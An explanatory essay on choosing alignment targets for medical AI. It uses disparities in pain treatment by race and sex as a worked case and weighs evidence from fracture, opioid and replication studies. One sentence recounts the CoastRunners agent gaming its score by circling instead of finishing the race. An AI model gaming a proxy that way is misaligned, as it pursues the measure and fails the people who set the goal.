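# Aligning AI to expert practice when the experts are known to be biased: the case of pain treatment

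## What would it mean to align an AI to expert practice?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values. In medicine, developers usually want software that makes decisions the way good doctors do, so they train it on what doctors have written, chosen and approved. But doctors make mistakes, and if most of them make the same mistake, software that learns from them will learn it too.

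Researchers have studied for decades how doctors treat pain, and many studies report that some groups of patients, including Black Americans, get less relief than others for the same complaint. Anyone who builds an AI system to advise on pain relief must therefore choose whether it should do what doctors do, what their profession holds they should do, or whatever leaves patients best off, since these can differ.

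### Alignment targets

An alignment target is whatever developers train or instruct an AI system to match or achieve. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that people have to set the target in advance, because a critic who infers misalignment from a bad result can apply the word to any failure. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as possible targets. If a patient with a broken arm tells the nurse not to bother with painkillers because the ward looks busy, her instruction probably goes against her interests.

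*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) considers software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. A false alarm inconveniences the patient, but a missed case can kill, so suppose that under medical ethics a miss counts as 99 times worse. Engineers can write that ratio into the loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors during training. In the experiments, a model trained this way did worse by the 99-to-1 standard than one that was trained without the weights and had its predictions adjusted afterwards. So even when the target is clear, the obvious way to train toward it can fail. With pain treatment, developers first have to decide what the target should be.

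It also has to take a form that a computer can use, which usually means a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Gabriel's example is a racing game called CoastRunners, in which an AI agent learned to maximize its score by driving in endless circles instead of finishing the race. A hospital may want its patients out of pain but have reliable records only of whether a nurse gave them a drug.

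### Why medicine turns to its experts

*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes how human judgment gets into a language model. The model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Then hired people write example answers for it to copy, others rank its outputs, and further training pushes it toward the answers they prefer. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, about 40 contractors did this work.

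Developers of medical AI use doctors instead of contractors to judge answers. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,034 medical questions that people had asked chatbots, each with two competing answers, and had three physicians choose the better answer in every pair. A language model then drafted a list of criteria to explain each choice, and physicians corrected the list until two physicians accepted it. The result was used to train a new model.

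Expert judgment is attractive partly because it is so plentiful. Every hospital visit leaves decisions in a chart, and each decision can serve as a label, the recorded answer that a model learns to predict. Fresh judgments cost more, though not an enormous amount. In the ClinAlign project, 111 physicians worked 632 hours for $15,173, or roughly two dollars per question. Lyu and colleagues still call the process expensive and hard to scale, so a hospital's existing charts must be tempting.

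Experts also know things that nobody has written down. Many of the physicians' corrections in ClinAlign concerned what a particular situation called for, how much weight to put on safety, and how to talk to the person asking, and had little to do with facts. A doctor may be unable to state this skill as a rule but still show it in their decisions, so a system that learns from those decisions has some chance of picking it up.

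Expert practice also carries professional authority. *MedPAIR* (2025), which compares the details that physicians and language models treat as relevant, describes alignment with physicians' understanding as essential for the medical establishment to accept AI. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026) proposes to assure health AI through specified values, training and oversight, which already underpin professional standards. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) uses language models to grade health assistants and checks those grades against licensed clinicians' scores. The grades fall within one level of the clinicians' scores 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the quality being graded.

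Gabriel doubts that developers can avoid making a moral decision by having an AI learn from experts. They still have to decide who counts as an expert and whose behavior to include in the data. They also can't determine what people ought to do just from a record of what people do, since "people could be mistaken."

In a hospital, such a system would most likely be clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians advice, alerts, scores or default orders for a particular patient. It might read the chart of someone with a broken arm and suggest a painkiller and dose to the doctor.

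### How clinicians assess and treat pain

The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembling one that is. In its notes, IASP adds that pain is always personal, that it cannot be inferred from activity in sensory neurons alone, and that others should respect a person's report of it.

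Clinicians begin by asking patients to rate their pain. On the numeric rating scale, the patient picks a number from 0 to 10. The visual analog scale is a 100-millimeter line running from "no pain" to "worst imaginable pain." *FDA-Regulated Clinical Trials vs. Real-World Data* lists both among the most common measures in pain trials. For patients who cannot report reliably, such as some people with dementia, clinicians use checklists of facial expression, sounds, movement and breathing, though *Generative AI as a bounded elicitation and evidence-synthesis layer for pain assessment* warns that no single behavior is specific to pain.

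Clinicians have no blood test or scan to check a patient's pain rating against. *Beyond Pain Scores* (Larsson and Eriksson, 2026) reviews the candidates, from inflammatory molecules to brain imaging, and reports that none has reached routine clinical use. Fear, anxiety and earlier experiences of pain can all shift the rating a patient gives, but self-report remains the accepted standard because nothing better has replaced it.

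Doctors also estimate patients' pain, and their estimates tend to be lower than the patients' own. In *Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians*, a small study of 77 emergency patients, patients rated their pain at 7.0 on average and physicians rated it at 6.3. The physician's rating was lower than the patient's in 70% of cases and higher in 17%. *Pain Assessment in the Emergency Department*, for which physicians rated patients on video, found moderate agreement between physicians' and patients' ratings, with lower physician scores for younger patients and those triaged as less urgent.

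These figures help to separate noise from shared bias. Noise is variation between or within experts that has no common direction, and averaging their judgments reduces it. A shared bias is an error that most experts make in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. If a patient reports a 7 and three doctors guess 5, 7 and 9, their average matches the patient's rating. If they guess 5, 5 and 6, the average is too low, and consulting more doctors with the same habits will not correct it. The results for the 77 emergency patients look more like the second example, assuming each patient's own number is the truth.

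Painkillers, or analgesics, are broadly divided into opioids, such as morphine and the weaker codeine, and non-opioids, such as paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) and anti-inflammatory drugs like ibuprofen. Doctors can err in either direction. *Physiological framework for non-invasive detection and objective nociception activity in communicative patients* links too little pain relief to harmful stress responses and slower recovery, and too much opioid to side effects and a risk of addiction.

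### A fracture study from Atlanta

A broken arm or leg is a convenient test of how doctors treat pain, because the injury shows on an X-ray, it reliably hurts, and few people would dispute that it calls for relief. Todd, Deaton and colleagues (2000), in *Ethnicity and analgesic practice*, reviewed 40 months of records from one urban emergency department in Atlanta and included every Black or White patient with a new, isolated long-bone fracture (127 Black and 90 White patients). They removed ethnic identifiers from the charts. A physician then recorded the details of injury and treatment, and a nurse recorded who had received an analgesic.

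Of the White patients, 74% had received an analgesic, compared with 57% of the Black patients. A Black patient's risk of getting no analgesic was 66% higher than a White patient's, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 150% higher, which is wide because the study was small. The charts recorded similar complaints of pain in the two groups, but this is weaker evidence of equal pain than matching scores on a 0-10 scale would be, because it depends on what staff wrote down. The gap remained after statistical adjustment for other differences between the patients, including, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the study, time of arrival, time since the fracture and total time in the department.

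The difference of 17 percentage points is a disparity, meaning any difference in treatment between groups, whether or not it is an error. Undertreatment means that a patient got less pain relief than the condition calls for by some stated standard, which is a stronger claim. The Atlanta figures are old. *Race, ethnicity, and management of pain from long-bone fractures* (2008) found no such gap in two other urban departments, and Jehle, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Equity in the Early Pain Management of Long Bone Fractures*, found that a gap across 57 American healthcare organizations had closed by 2021–2023. The Atlanta study serves here as a worked example because its numbers are simple and its patients had much the same injury.

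### What "expert consensus" can mean

People who want an AI to follow expert consensus may mean recorded decisions, experts' stated opinions or written guidelines. These three differ on how to treat pain from broken bones.

Todd and colleagues counted recorded decisions. Most patients in both groups got an analgesic, but 26% of White patients and 43% of Black patients did not.

Doctors who reflect on the matter may give a quite different answer. *Oligoanalgesia* (Hoffman, 2000), a physician's commentary named after the medical term for giving too little pain relief, said that doctors should be appalled by both percentages and accept nothing short of 100% compliance with the duty to assess and medicate pain. Hoffman had also asked 10 to 15 emergency medicine residents for the analgesic dose of morphine, and none gave the answer he considered correct, which was as much as it takes to relieve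 the pain. Stated opinion can therefore be stricter than practice and still vary considerably between doctors.

Researchers gather such opinions more systematically with written cases. For *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (2016), Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues had 222 white medical students and residents read about one Black and one white patient, rate each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommend a medication. The physician votes behind ClinAlign are also stated opinions. Lyu and colleagues call the majority vote the "clinician consensus preference," although the three physicians were unanimous on only 55% of the questions. The physicians' overall kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.47.

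Guidelines are the written recommendations of a profession or public body. NICE, which writes guidance for the health service in England, tells clinicians to assess fracture pain regularly with a suitable scale and base the choice of drug on the result. It recommends offering adults with a suspected long-bone fracture of the arm or lower leg oral paracetamol for mild pain, paracetamol with codeine for moderate pain, and intravenous paracetamol supplemented with morphine for severe pain, with the clinician adjusting the morphine dose until it works. It urges caution with intravenous opioids in frail or older adults, but it recommends pain relief at every level of pain. Practice can fall well short of a guideline for minority and nonminority patients alike. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study of patients with advanced cancer in which 50% of nonminority and 35% of minority patients had the prescriptions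 that World Health Organization guidelines called for.

### Three targets for the same 2,000 patients

Suppose that 1,000 White and 1,000 Black patients arrive at a hospital with broken long bones and similar complaints of pain, and that doctors treat them at the Atlanta rates. The doctors give an analgesic to 740 of the White patients and 570 of the Black patients, so 260 White patients and 430 Black patients go without. The hospital wants a decision-support system that recommends pain relief for patients like these, and the developers have to choose its target.

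Expert practice is what professionals actually decide, as recorded in their charts, labels and ratings. An imitation target built from these records rewards an AI for making the same decisions as the experts. If the hospital's charts were the labels, a perfect score would require the AI to recommend an analgesic for exactly the 740 White and 570 Black patients whom the doctors treated. That AI would be fully aligned in Großmann's sense, and anyone who called it misaligned would have to name a different target.

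An idealized norm is a standard for what experts would or should do if they were informed, consistent and free of known errors. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) defends this type of target, arguing that an AI system should meet the ideals appropriate to its role. On this view, people's ratings during training are evidence for working out the standard, so the same physician votes could be used to imitate physicians or to help reconstruct a norm. Under a norm like Robert Hoffman's or NICE's, the system would offer everyone in pain relief at a strength that fits the severity. For the 2,000 patients with fresh fractures, that means offering relief to close to 1,000 in each group. Raising the treatment rate for Black patients to that of White patients would not be enough, because 260 White patients also went without relief.

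An outcome-based target is defined by what happens to the patient, which developers could measure as reported pain an hour later, harm in the following months, or some combination of the two. Under this target, the system should choose for each of the 2,000 patients the treatment expected to reduce reported pain the most without serious later harm. We can't tell from the Atlanta figures how many analgesics the system would give, or which kinds, because the study mainly measured who received a drug, not how much it helped.

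## How strong is the evidence that some patients' pain is undertreated?

The choice between the three targets matters most if doctors' decisions depart from what patients need. The Atlanta study suggests they do, but it covers only 217 patients at one hospital in the early 1990s. Developers who train a system on last year's charts need to know whether the same gap exists at other hospitals and whether it has lasted.

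Researchers have mostly studied this in two ways. Some use medical records to compare the drugs given to different groups of patients. This captures real treatment, but the groups may differ in ways the records miss. Others describe an imaginary patient, vary only the race or sex, and ask clinicians how much pain the patient is in and what they would prescribe. The patients are otherwise identical, but no real person is in pain or gets treated. Almost all of this work measures disparities between groups, not whether any group gets too little treatment.

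### Race and ethnicity in medical records

Lee, Le Saux and colleagues (2019), in *Racial and ethnic disparities in the management of acute pain*, pooled research on American emergency and urgent care from 1990 to 2018. The fourteen studies that met their criteria included 7,070 White, 3,125 Black and 1,538 Hispanic patients, and eight of the studies concerned long-bone fractures. The main result was that Black patients' odds of receiving any painkiller were 0.60 times White patients' odds, where the odds are the chance of getting a painkiller divided by the chance of not getting one. The 95% confidence interval for this odds ratio was 0.43 to 0.83, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

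When most people get a treatment, odds ratios make the difference between groups look larger than it is. Lee and colleagues describe an odds ratio of 0.60 as "40% less likely," but if 74% of White patients get a painkiller, as in Atlanta, their odds are 0.74/0.26, or about 2.85. Multiplying by 0.60 gives Black patients odds of 1.71, or a 63% chance of getting one. The gap is 11 percentage points, which makes Black patients about 15% less likely to get a painkiller.

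Some of the other results depend on the statistical model. A fixed-effect model assumes that every study estimates the same true gap, while a random-effects model lets the gap vary from place to place and usually gives wider intervals. For Hispanic patients receiving any painkiller, the fixed-effect odds ratio is 0.70 (0.57 to 0.87) and the random-effects ratio is 0.75 (0.52 to 1.09), which is compatible with no gap. The same happens with opioids for Black patients. Hospitals surely differ, so the wider intervals seem the better guide. Results also varied between studies, and five of the fracture studies found no significant association with race or ethnicity.

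A newer meta-analysis, *Racial Disparities in Opioid Prescribing in the United States* (Hirani, Benkli and colleagues, 2024), found clearer gaps for opioids than for painkillers in general. It combined 11 studies from various medical settings with an earlier meta-analysis. The odds ratio for receiving opioids, compared with White patients, was 0.83 (0.73 to 0.94) for Black patients and 0.80 (0.72 to 0.88) for Hispanic patients. Neither gap was statistically significant for painkillers overall. Researchers compared Black and White patients' opioid treatment in 15 groups of patients. Black patients got fewer opioids in seven groups and more in one, and the other seven showed no significant difference. None of the newer studies had data from after 2016.

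Thompson, Stathi and colleagues (2023), in *Trends in Racial Inequalities*, used an annual survey that samples visits to emergency departments across the US. This avoids a weakness of meta-analyses, whose studies cover only the hospitals that researchers chose to examine. They identified 203,854 pain-related visits by Black or White patients from 1999 to 2020. Doctors prescribed opioids at 40% of White patients' visits and 32% of Black patients' visits. Black patients were 1.25 times as likely to get only non-opioid painkillers. Adjusting for insurance, region, and the type and severity of pain made little difference, and the gap did not change meaningfully over the 22 years.

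"Pain-related visits" is a broad category, and statistical adjustment may not make the patients fully comparable. In *Racial Disparities in Opioid Analgesia Administration Among Adult Emergency Department Patients*, Jarman, Hwang and colleagues (2022) studied only abdominal pain, in 7,367 adults who came to one academic hospital in 2019 and 2020. After adjustment for age, sex, urgency, recent visits and first pain score, the odds ratio for receiving an opioid, relative to White patients, was 0.62 for Black patients, 0.64 for Asian patients and 0.73 for Hispanic patients. Before adjustment, the ratio for Black patients was 0.79, so differences in these factors had masked part of the gap. Among the 362 patients who had surgery within a day, the ratio for Black patients was 0.55, but the group was so small that the confidence interval ran from 0.22 to 1.40.

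Results outside emergency departments vary more. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Prescribing of Pain Medication* covers 94,422 pain-related visits to American primary care doctors from 1999 to 2019 and reports no difference between Black and White patients. But White patients were 1.61 times as likely to get opioids as a combined group of Asian, Pacific Islander and Native American patients, and non-Hispanic patients were 1.32 times as likely as Hispanic patients.

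*Ethnic disparities in opioid prescribing for cancer pain* covers cancer patients in their last three months of life, with data from 2011 to 2019. After adjustment, the rate of opioid prescriptions was 9% lower for Black patients and 7% lower for South Asian patients than for White patients. The quantity of opioid prescribed was 17% lower for Black patients and 31% lower for South Asian patients. Worries about long-term addiction should matter little in someone's last three months, so they are a less convincing explanation for these differences than they might be in an emergency department.

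### Children with fractures or suspected appendicitis

Guedj, Marini and colleagues (2021), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Pain Management of Children*, examined about 8,350 visits for a broken limb and 4,780 for suspected appendicitis at Boston Children's Hospital between 2011 and 2015. They expected Black and Hispanic children to get less pain relief by every measure, but the results for broken limbs were more complicated.

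| Children with limb fractures | No painkiller | Non-opioid only | Opioid |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 36.8% | 24.5% | 38.6% |
| Black | 25.7% | 45.7% | 28.6% |
| Hispanic | 30.0% | 41.7% | 28.3% |

Black and Hispanic children were less likely than White children to get an opioid but more likely to get a painkiller of any kind. After adjustment for pain score, age, insurance, urgency and other factors, the odds ratios for opioids were 0.61 for Black children and 0.66 for Hispanic children. For any painkiller, they were 1.63 and 1.43, respectively. Among children with suspected appendicitis, the odds ratios for opioids were 0.75 and 0.78, and the groups did not differ significantly in whether they got any painkiller.

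If Guedj and colleagues had counted only whether a child got a painkiller, as in the main Atlanta comparison, they would have concluded that White children with fractures were the undertreated group. The adjusted figures already account for pain scores, which might otherwise explain why more Black children got a painkiller, since more of them arrived in severe pain (39%, against 24% of White children). Higher scores also generally made an opioid more likely. Developers could therefore reverse the racial pattern a model learns from these charts by training it to predict "any painkiller" instead of "opioid."

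Other research on children is mixed. Jehle and colleagues cite a study of 6,441 pediatric fracture visits from 2012 to 2019 in which opioid prescribing did not differ significantly by race or ethnicity. Kerolle, Browne and colleagues (2025), in *Racial and Ethnic Differences in ED Analgesia Among Injured Children*, studied 480 children who came by ambulance to 10 emergency departments. Hispanic children waited a median of 55 minutes for their first painkiller, compared with 37 for White children and 38 for Black children. The wait for opioids did not differ significantly between the groups.

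### Women and men

*Gender disparity in analgesic treatment of emergency department patients* (Chen, Shofer and colleagues, 2008) enrolled 981 adults who came to an urban emergency department with abdominal pain. Men and women had similar average pain scores, according to NEJM Clinician's summary, but 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid, and 60% of women and 67% of men received any painkiller. After adjustment for age, race, urgency and pain score, women were still 13% to 25% less likely to get an opioid. Women also waited longer for pain relief, a median of 65 minutes compared with 49 for men. Men and women were equally likely to get non-opioids, so here too the gap was mainly in opioids.

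*Sex bias in pain management decisions* (Guzikevits and colleagues, 2024) combines patient records with an experiment. The records came from emergency departments in two countries and included 21,851 discharge notes for patients who came in with pain. Doctors prescribed painkillers to women less often than to men, even after adjustment for reported pain and many features of the patient, physician and department. Male and female doctors both did this. Nurses were also 10% less likely to record a woman's pain score, so a system trained on these charts would have less information about women's pain. In the experiment, 109 nurses read case descriptions and judged women's pain to be less intense than men's. Because they were judging descriptions, differences in patients' actual conditions can't explain that result.

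Newer data also show delays for women. *Time to Analgesia Provision for Abdominal Pain Presentations in the Emergency Department* reports that women waited a median of 16 minutes longer than men for their first dose of painkiller, although their pain scores, urgency and final diagnoses hardly differed. In *Retrospective Analysis of Disparities in Timing*, the median wait was 76 minutes for women and 57 for men, and women waited 13% longer after adjustment. But when younger and older adults were analyzed separately, the adjusted difference was only 1% for younger adults, which is not statistically significant, and 5% for older adults. Much of the 13% may therefore reflect age, since older patients of both sexes waited longer. Ambulance crews in the same study gave painkillers to women and men at about the same rate.

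Not every study finds that women do worse. *The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia* cites emergency department studies that found no difference, or found that women got painkillers more often. The review *Medical student perceptions of gender and pain* reports that eight of nine studies concluded that a patient's gender influenced how students saw the patient's pain, but it describes only two as finding lower ratings for women when everything else about the patient was identical.

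### False beliefs about Black and White bodies

Records can show that treatment differs without showing why. In 2016, Hoffman and colleagues tested one explanation, that some people believe Black people are biologically different and feel less pain.

For their first study, they recruited 92 White American adults without medical training through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants rated how much 18 mishaps, such as slamming a hand in a car door, would hurt them. They then rated how much the same mishaps would hurt either a Black person or a White person, chosen at random for each participant. Finally, they judged 15 statements about biological differences between Black and White people, 11 of which were false.

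On average, participants rated the Black person's pain lower than the White person's. Participants whose belief in the false statements was one standard deviation above average showed this difference, and those one standard deviation below average did not. This interaction between race and belief had a P value of 0.040, just under the usual 5% threshold. If the effect of race did not depend on belief, a result at least this strong would come up about 4% of the time.

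In the second study, half of the 222 White medical students and residents rated at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true, compared with 73% of the lay participants. For some of the false statements, the table gives the percentage who endorsed each one, counting "possibly true" as endorsement.

| False statement | Lay adults (92) | 1st-year students (63) | 2nd-year students (72) | 3rd-year students (59) | Residents (28) |
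|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people's skin is thicker | 58 | 40 | 42 | 22 | 25 |
| Black people's blood coagulates more quickly | 39 | 29 | 17 | 3 | 4 |
| Black people age more slowly | 23 | 21 | 28 | 12 | 14 |
| Black people's nerve endings are less sensitive | 20 | 8 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Average across all 11 false statements | 22 | 15 | 16 | 5 | 7 |

Endorsement was much lower among third-year students and residents than among beginners, though there were only 28 residents, so 4% of them is one person. The belief about skin was common at every stage.

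Each trainee judged one Black and one White patient, one with a broken ankle and the other with a kidney stone. Each case stated the patient's race and used a stereotypically Black or White name. Overall, the trainees did not rate Black patients' pain significantly lower, but the racial difference in ratings again depended on their false beliefs. Trainees one standard deviation above average in false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain 0.45 points lower than the White patient's on the 0-10 scale, while those one standard deviation below average rated it 0.48 points higher. Hoffman and colleagues had not expected this reversed bias and suggest that these trainees may have been compensating for disparities they knew about, or reflecting the fact that Black patients tend to report more pain. Most of the shift between trainees with weaker and stronger false beliefs came from their ratings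 of the White patient.

Hoffman and colleagues scored the treatment recommendations by first asking 10 experienced physicians what they would prescribe. Nine chose an opioid for the ankle and eight chose one for the kidney stone. These choices matched World Health Organization guidance, so the researchers counted any answer that included an opioid as accurate and any other answer, including ibuprofen and acetaminophen, as inaccurate. By that standard, trainees with more false beliefs were 15 percentage points less accurate for the Black patient than for the White patient. Trainees with fewer false beliefs showed no significant difference, despite their reversed bias in rating pain. "Accurate" here means agreeing with most of a small panel, and the same scoring would have marked one panel member wrong on the ankle and two on the kidney stone.

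The treatment result is also statistically weaker than the one for pain ratings. The interaction has a P value of 0.002 for pain ratings and 0.018 for treatment, and the latter rises to 0.054 and 0.061 under two common alternative models. Neither effect appeared among the 106 participants who were not White. Hoffman and colleagues measured the trainees' beliefs without trying to change them, so the study can't establish that the beliefs caused the different recommendations.

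### The failed replication

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, repeated 26 Mechanical Turk experiments from the same journal as Hoffman and colleagues' paper. They chose one central result from each paper and recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect two-thirds as large as the original. For the lay study of pain, they recruited 503 participants, compared with 92 in the original. They counted a replication as successful if the effect was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original.

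Hoffman and colleagues' result in laypeople did not replicate. A replication atlas run by FORRT, an open-science organization, records the failure and lists no other attempt to repeat their work. Only 14 of the 26 results in the replication project held up, and the effects averaged 45% of their original size. The lay effect could still be real but much smaller than first reported. But there was never much evidence for it, with a P value of 0.040 from 92 people, and the replication's larger sample should count for more.

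As far as the atlas shows, nobody has retested the study of medical trainees. A related study that used the same list of beliefs and found the same kind of interaction failed to replicate, which is some reason to trust the trainee study less. But that failure is no reason to doubt the trainee study's separate finding that many trainees endorsed false statements.

Other studies support the broader idea that people underestimate Black patients' pain. *What factors fuel racial bias in pain perception and treatment?* combines 40 experiments by one research team, with 6,252 participants, and reports that both Black and White participants saw pain less readily on Black faces than on White ones. Hoffman and colleagues also cite a study of real patients, in which physicians underestimated the pain of 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of other patients.

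The causes of this in individual doctors are less clear. In *The interaction of patient race, provider bias, and clinical ambiguity*, 129 residents and fellows made decisions about 12 computer-simulated patients in acute pain. Whether a case was clear or ambiguous affected their decisions for White patients but not for Black patients. The doctors' scores on tests of implicit and explicit racial bias did not explain the differences in how they responded to race.

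### Has the gap closed?

The gap between Black and White patients in pain treatment for broken bones may have disappeared. Jehle and colleagues compared Black and White patients of the same age and gender across 57 healthcare organizations. *Analgesia Disparities in Hispanic vs White Patients with Long Bone Fractures* (2026), a similar analysis across 64 organizations, reports a less encouraging result for Hispanic patients.

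| Long-bone fracture patients who received an opioid | Minority group | White |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients, 2003–2008 | 14.4% | 20.7% |
| Black patients, 2013–2018 | 38.8% | 40.1% |
| Black patients, 2021–2023 | 45.0% | 44.8% |
| Hispanic patients, 2004–2009 | 10.4% | 21.4% |
| Hispanic patients, 2019–2024 | 42.0% | 49.3% |

The gap between Hispanic and White patients narrowed from 11 percentage points to about 7. It was wider among patients with broken thigh bones: 66.7% of Hispanic patients and 77.7% of White patients received an opioid in the latest period. Non-opioids followed the same pattern as opioids in both analyses: by 2021–2023, there was no significant difference between Black and White patients, but there was still one between Hispanic and White patients.

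The data behind these trends have several weaknesses. Jehle and colleagues had no pain scores or doses, so they could tell only whether a patient got any of the drug. They did not know the race of about a fifth of patients. Many organizations joined the database recently, and the researchers could not tell which hospital a patient came from, so a changing mix of hospitals might account for part of the trend. The early figures also look suspiciously low. They show only a fifth of White patients with broken bones getting an opioid in 2003–2008, while Thompson and colleagues found that 40% of White patients with any kind of pain got one across 1999–2020. Incomplete early records may explain this. The most recent figures are probably more reliable, and they show equal treatment.

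Thompson and colleagues, however, found no meaningful narrowing of the gap for pain in general. Different study dates can't fully explain this disagreement, because the fracture gap had already shrunk to 1.3 points by 2013–2018, well within the period their study covered.

More recent data also suggest that the gap persists for pain other than fractures. *Black Patients Are Administered Opioid Pain Medications Less Often* (Wong, Jensen and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 2.4 million emergency visits for pain by people aged 30 to 39, from January 2022 to February 2024. Two teams working separately for Epic, a medical-records software company, both found that Black patients got opioids less often than White patients with a similar pulse or blood pressure. Black and Hispanic patients got non-opioids more often than White patients. The researchers acknowledge that pulse and blood pressure are poor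 guides to pain, so this comparison is cruder than one that uses pain scores. But the study is large, and its results match the pattern in the national survey.

Doctors may now treat Black and White patients alike when an X-ray settles the diagnosis, but still treat them differently when they have to rely more on the patient's account. That would reconcile these results and fit the abdominal pain data from 2019 and 2020. It can be only part of the answer, though, because it doesn't explain why Hispanic patients with broken bones still get fewer opioids. Language barriers might contribute to that difference, but neither fracture analysis tested them.

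### Which findings are firm

The strongest evidence is that Black patients in American emergency departments get opioids for pain less often than White patients. This holds in a national sample over two decades, in a study that adjusts for pain scores, and in records that run into 2024. There is also good evidence that Hispanic patients get fewer opioids, and the evidence for fractures is more recent. There is fairly good evidence that women with abdominal pain get relief more slowly than men, although the size of the delay varies and some studies of other kinds of pain find no gap between the sexes.

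Studies disagree on whether minority patients are less likely to get *any* painkiller. Lee and colleagues found that Black patients were, Hirani and colleagues found no significant difference, and Guedj and colleagues found the reverse in children with fractures. The role of false biological beliefs is also contested, and the 2016 experiments do not establish that these beliefs explain what doctors do.

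The evidence of a Black-White gap in fracture treatment, including the Atlanta figures, may well be out of date. A developer might find no gap for an AI to learn in a hospital's recent fracture charts, but still find one in its charts for abdominal pain. The developer couldn't tell just from how often each group gets an opioid whether that difference is a mistake, or which group is being treated wrongly.

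## Is the treatment gap an error, and can practice data show it?

In the national survey of emergency departments, doctors prescribed opioids at 40% of White patients' pain-related visits and 32% of Black patients'. Suppose the two groups had the same needs. If opioids were right at 50% of visits, doctors undertreated both groups, and Black patients more. If opioids were right at 25% of visits, doctors overtreated both groups, and White patients more. If opioids were right at 36% of visits, doctors gave them to too few Black patients and too many White patients. The gap is 8 percentage points in all three cases, but a hospital would have to correct it differently each time. If the groups' needs differed, some of the gap might not be an error.

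It is easy to judge a gap in pain relief for broken bones, since nearly everyone with a broken bone should get some. Gaps in opioid prescribing are harder to judge because American doctors also spent years prescribing too many opioids.

### Did lower prescribing protect Black patients?

In NHPR's *Why Is The Opioid Epidemic Overwhelmingly White?* (2017), Andrew Kolodny, who co-directs an opioid policy research group at Brandeis University, argued that racial stereotypes had protected non-White patients from addiction because doctors prescribed opioids to them more cautiously. He suggested that doctors might worry more that a Black patient would become addicted or sell the pills, or might worry less about the patient's pain.

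*How Racial Bias May Have Saved 14,000 Black Lives* (Frakt and Monkovic, 2019) estimates how many Black lives lower rates of opioid prescribing may have saved. Black and White Americans died of prescription opioids at similar rates around 1999, but by 2010 the White rate was twice as high. The epidemiologist Mathew Kiang calculated for the article that 14,124 more Black Americans would have died between 1999 and 2017 if their death rate had matched the White rate. The calculation assumes that the public health response would have been the same, and it ignores any effect on heroin and fentanyl deaths. It also uses only death rates, so it would give the same number if prescribing had nothing to do with the difference.

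Kolodny went further in Heller Magazine's *Bridging the Disparities Gap in the Opioid Crisis* (2020), saying that doctors should have prescribed opioids very cautiously to everyone but prescribed them much too aggressively to White patients. He thinks many doctors couldn't imagine a White middle-class patient becoming addicted. On this view, the main mistake concerned White patients, and doctors treated Black patients more appropriately, though for bad reasons.

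There is good evidence that the supply of opioids drove deaths. Powell (2025), in *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis*, studied the launch of OxyContin, a strong opioid that Purdue Pharma began selling in 1996. At the time, five states made doctors prescribe such drugs on three-part forms, with one copy going to a state agency. Researchers for Purdue advised marketing OxyContin only in the other states, and doctors there prescribed much more of it. Powell found that exposure to the launch raised overdose deaths in every demographic group, including Black Americans. But racial differences in this effect did not seem large enough to explain some of the main racial gaps in overdose deaths. Doctors in the same state may still have prescribed more opioids to their White patients, as Kolodny believes. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions*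 names undertreatment as a partial explanation for lower overdose rates among Black Americans in the 1990s and 2000s. Another explanation it gives is that young people in many Black urban communities avoided opioids after seeing what crack and HIV had done to their elders.

*Association of Patient Race and Ethnicity With Differences in Opioid Prescribing* (Ly, 2021) compared patients of the same doctor, using records of 274,771 Americans aged 66 or older with new low back pain. After adjustment, a doctor prescribed opioids to 11.5% of White patients, 10.5% of Hispanic patients and 9.9% of Black patients. Over the following year, 1.8% of White patients, 0.5% of Hispanic patients and 1.4% of Black patients became long-term users, meaning they had prescriptions for at least 180 days of opioids.

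These figures allow a rough check on Kolodny's theory. Of 1,000 White patients, 115 got an opioid and 18 became long-term users, so at most about one prescription in six led to long-term use. At that rate, the 15 or so fewer prescriptions per 1,000 Black patients would account for two or three of the four fewer long-term users. For Hispanic patients, 10 fewer prescriptions would account for less than two of the 12 fewer long-term users. Cautious prescribing could therefore explain much of the difference for Black patients but little of it for Hispanic patients.

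In UCLA Health's *Do doctors treat pain differently based on their patients’ race?*, Ly answers the protection argument by saying that later harm to White patients does not absolve doctors of treating people's pain unequally. Opioids' dangers were less well known at the time, so few doctors could have been deliberately protecting Black patients from them. Frakt and Monkovic themselves point out that Black patients were more likely to endure unnecessary pain from illnesses like cancer.

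Whatever protection there was has not lasted, either. In 2023, 48.9 of every 100,000 Black Americans died of a drug overdose, compared with 33.1 for White Americans, according to *A comparison of opioid overdose risk behaviors by race and ethnicity*. A piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) warned that talk of protection is dangerous for the growing number of Black Americans with an opioid addiction. *Why Prescription Opioids Aren’t Only a Problem for White Americans* (Law, 2021) reports that Black and White Americans use prescription opioids at similar rates.

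Less prescribing does not always mean fewer deaths. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program* examines state laws that made doctors check a database before prescribing. From 2013 to 2020, these laws had no overall effect on deaths from commonly prescribed types of opioid, and total overdose deaths rose. Some people dependent on prescription opioids may have turned to heroin or fentanyl.

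Lower prescribing probably did save some Black lives in the late 1990s and 2000s, but nobody knows how many. The argument matters to developers mostly because it casts doubt on using White patients' treatment as the correct standard for everyone. In a hospital that overprescribes, raising other patients' treatment to match would spread the error to more patients.

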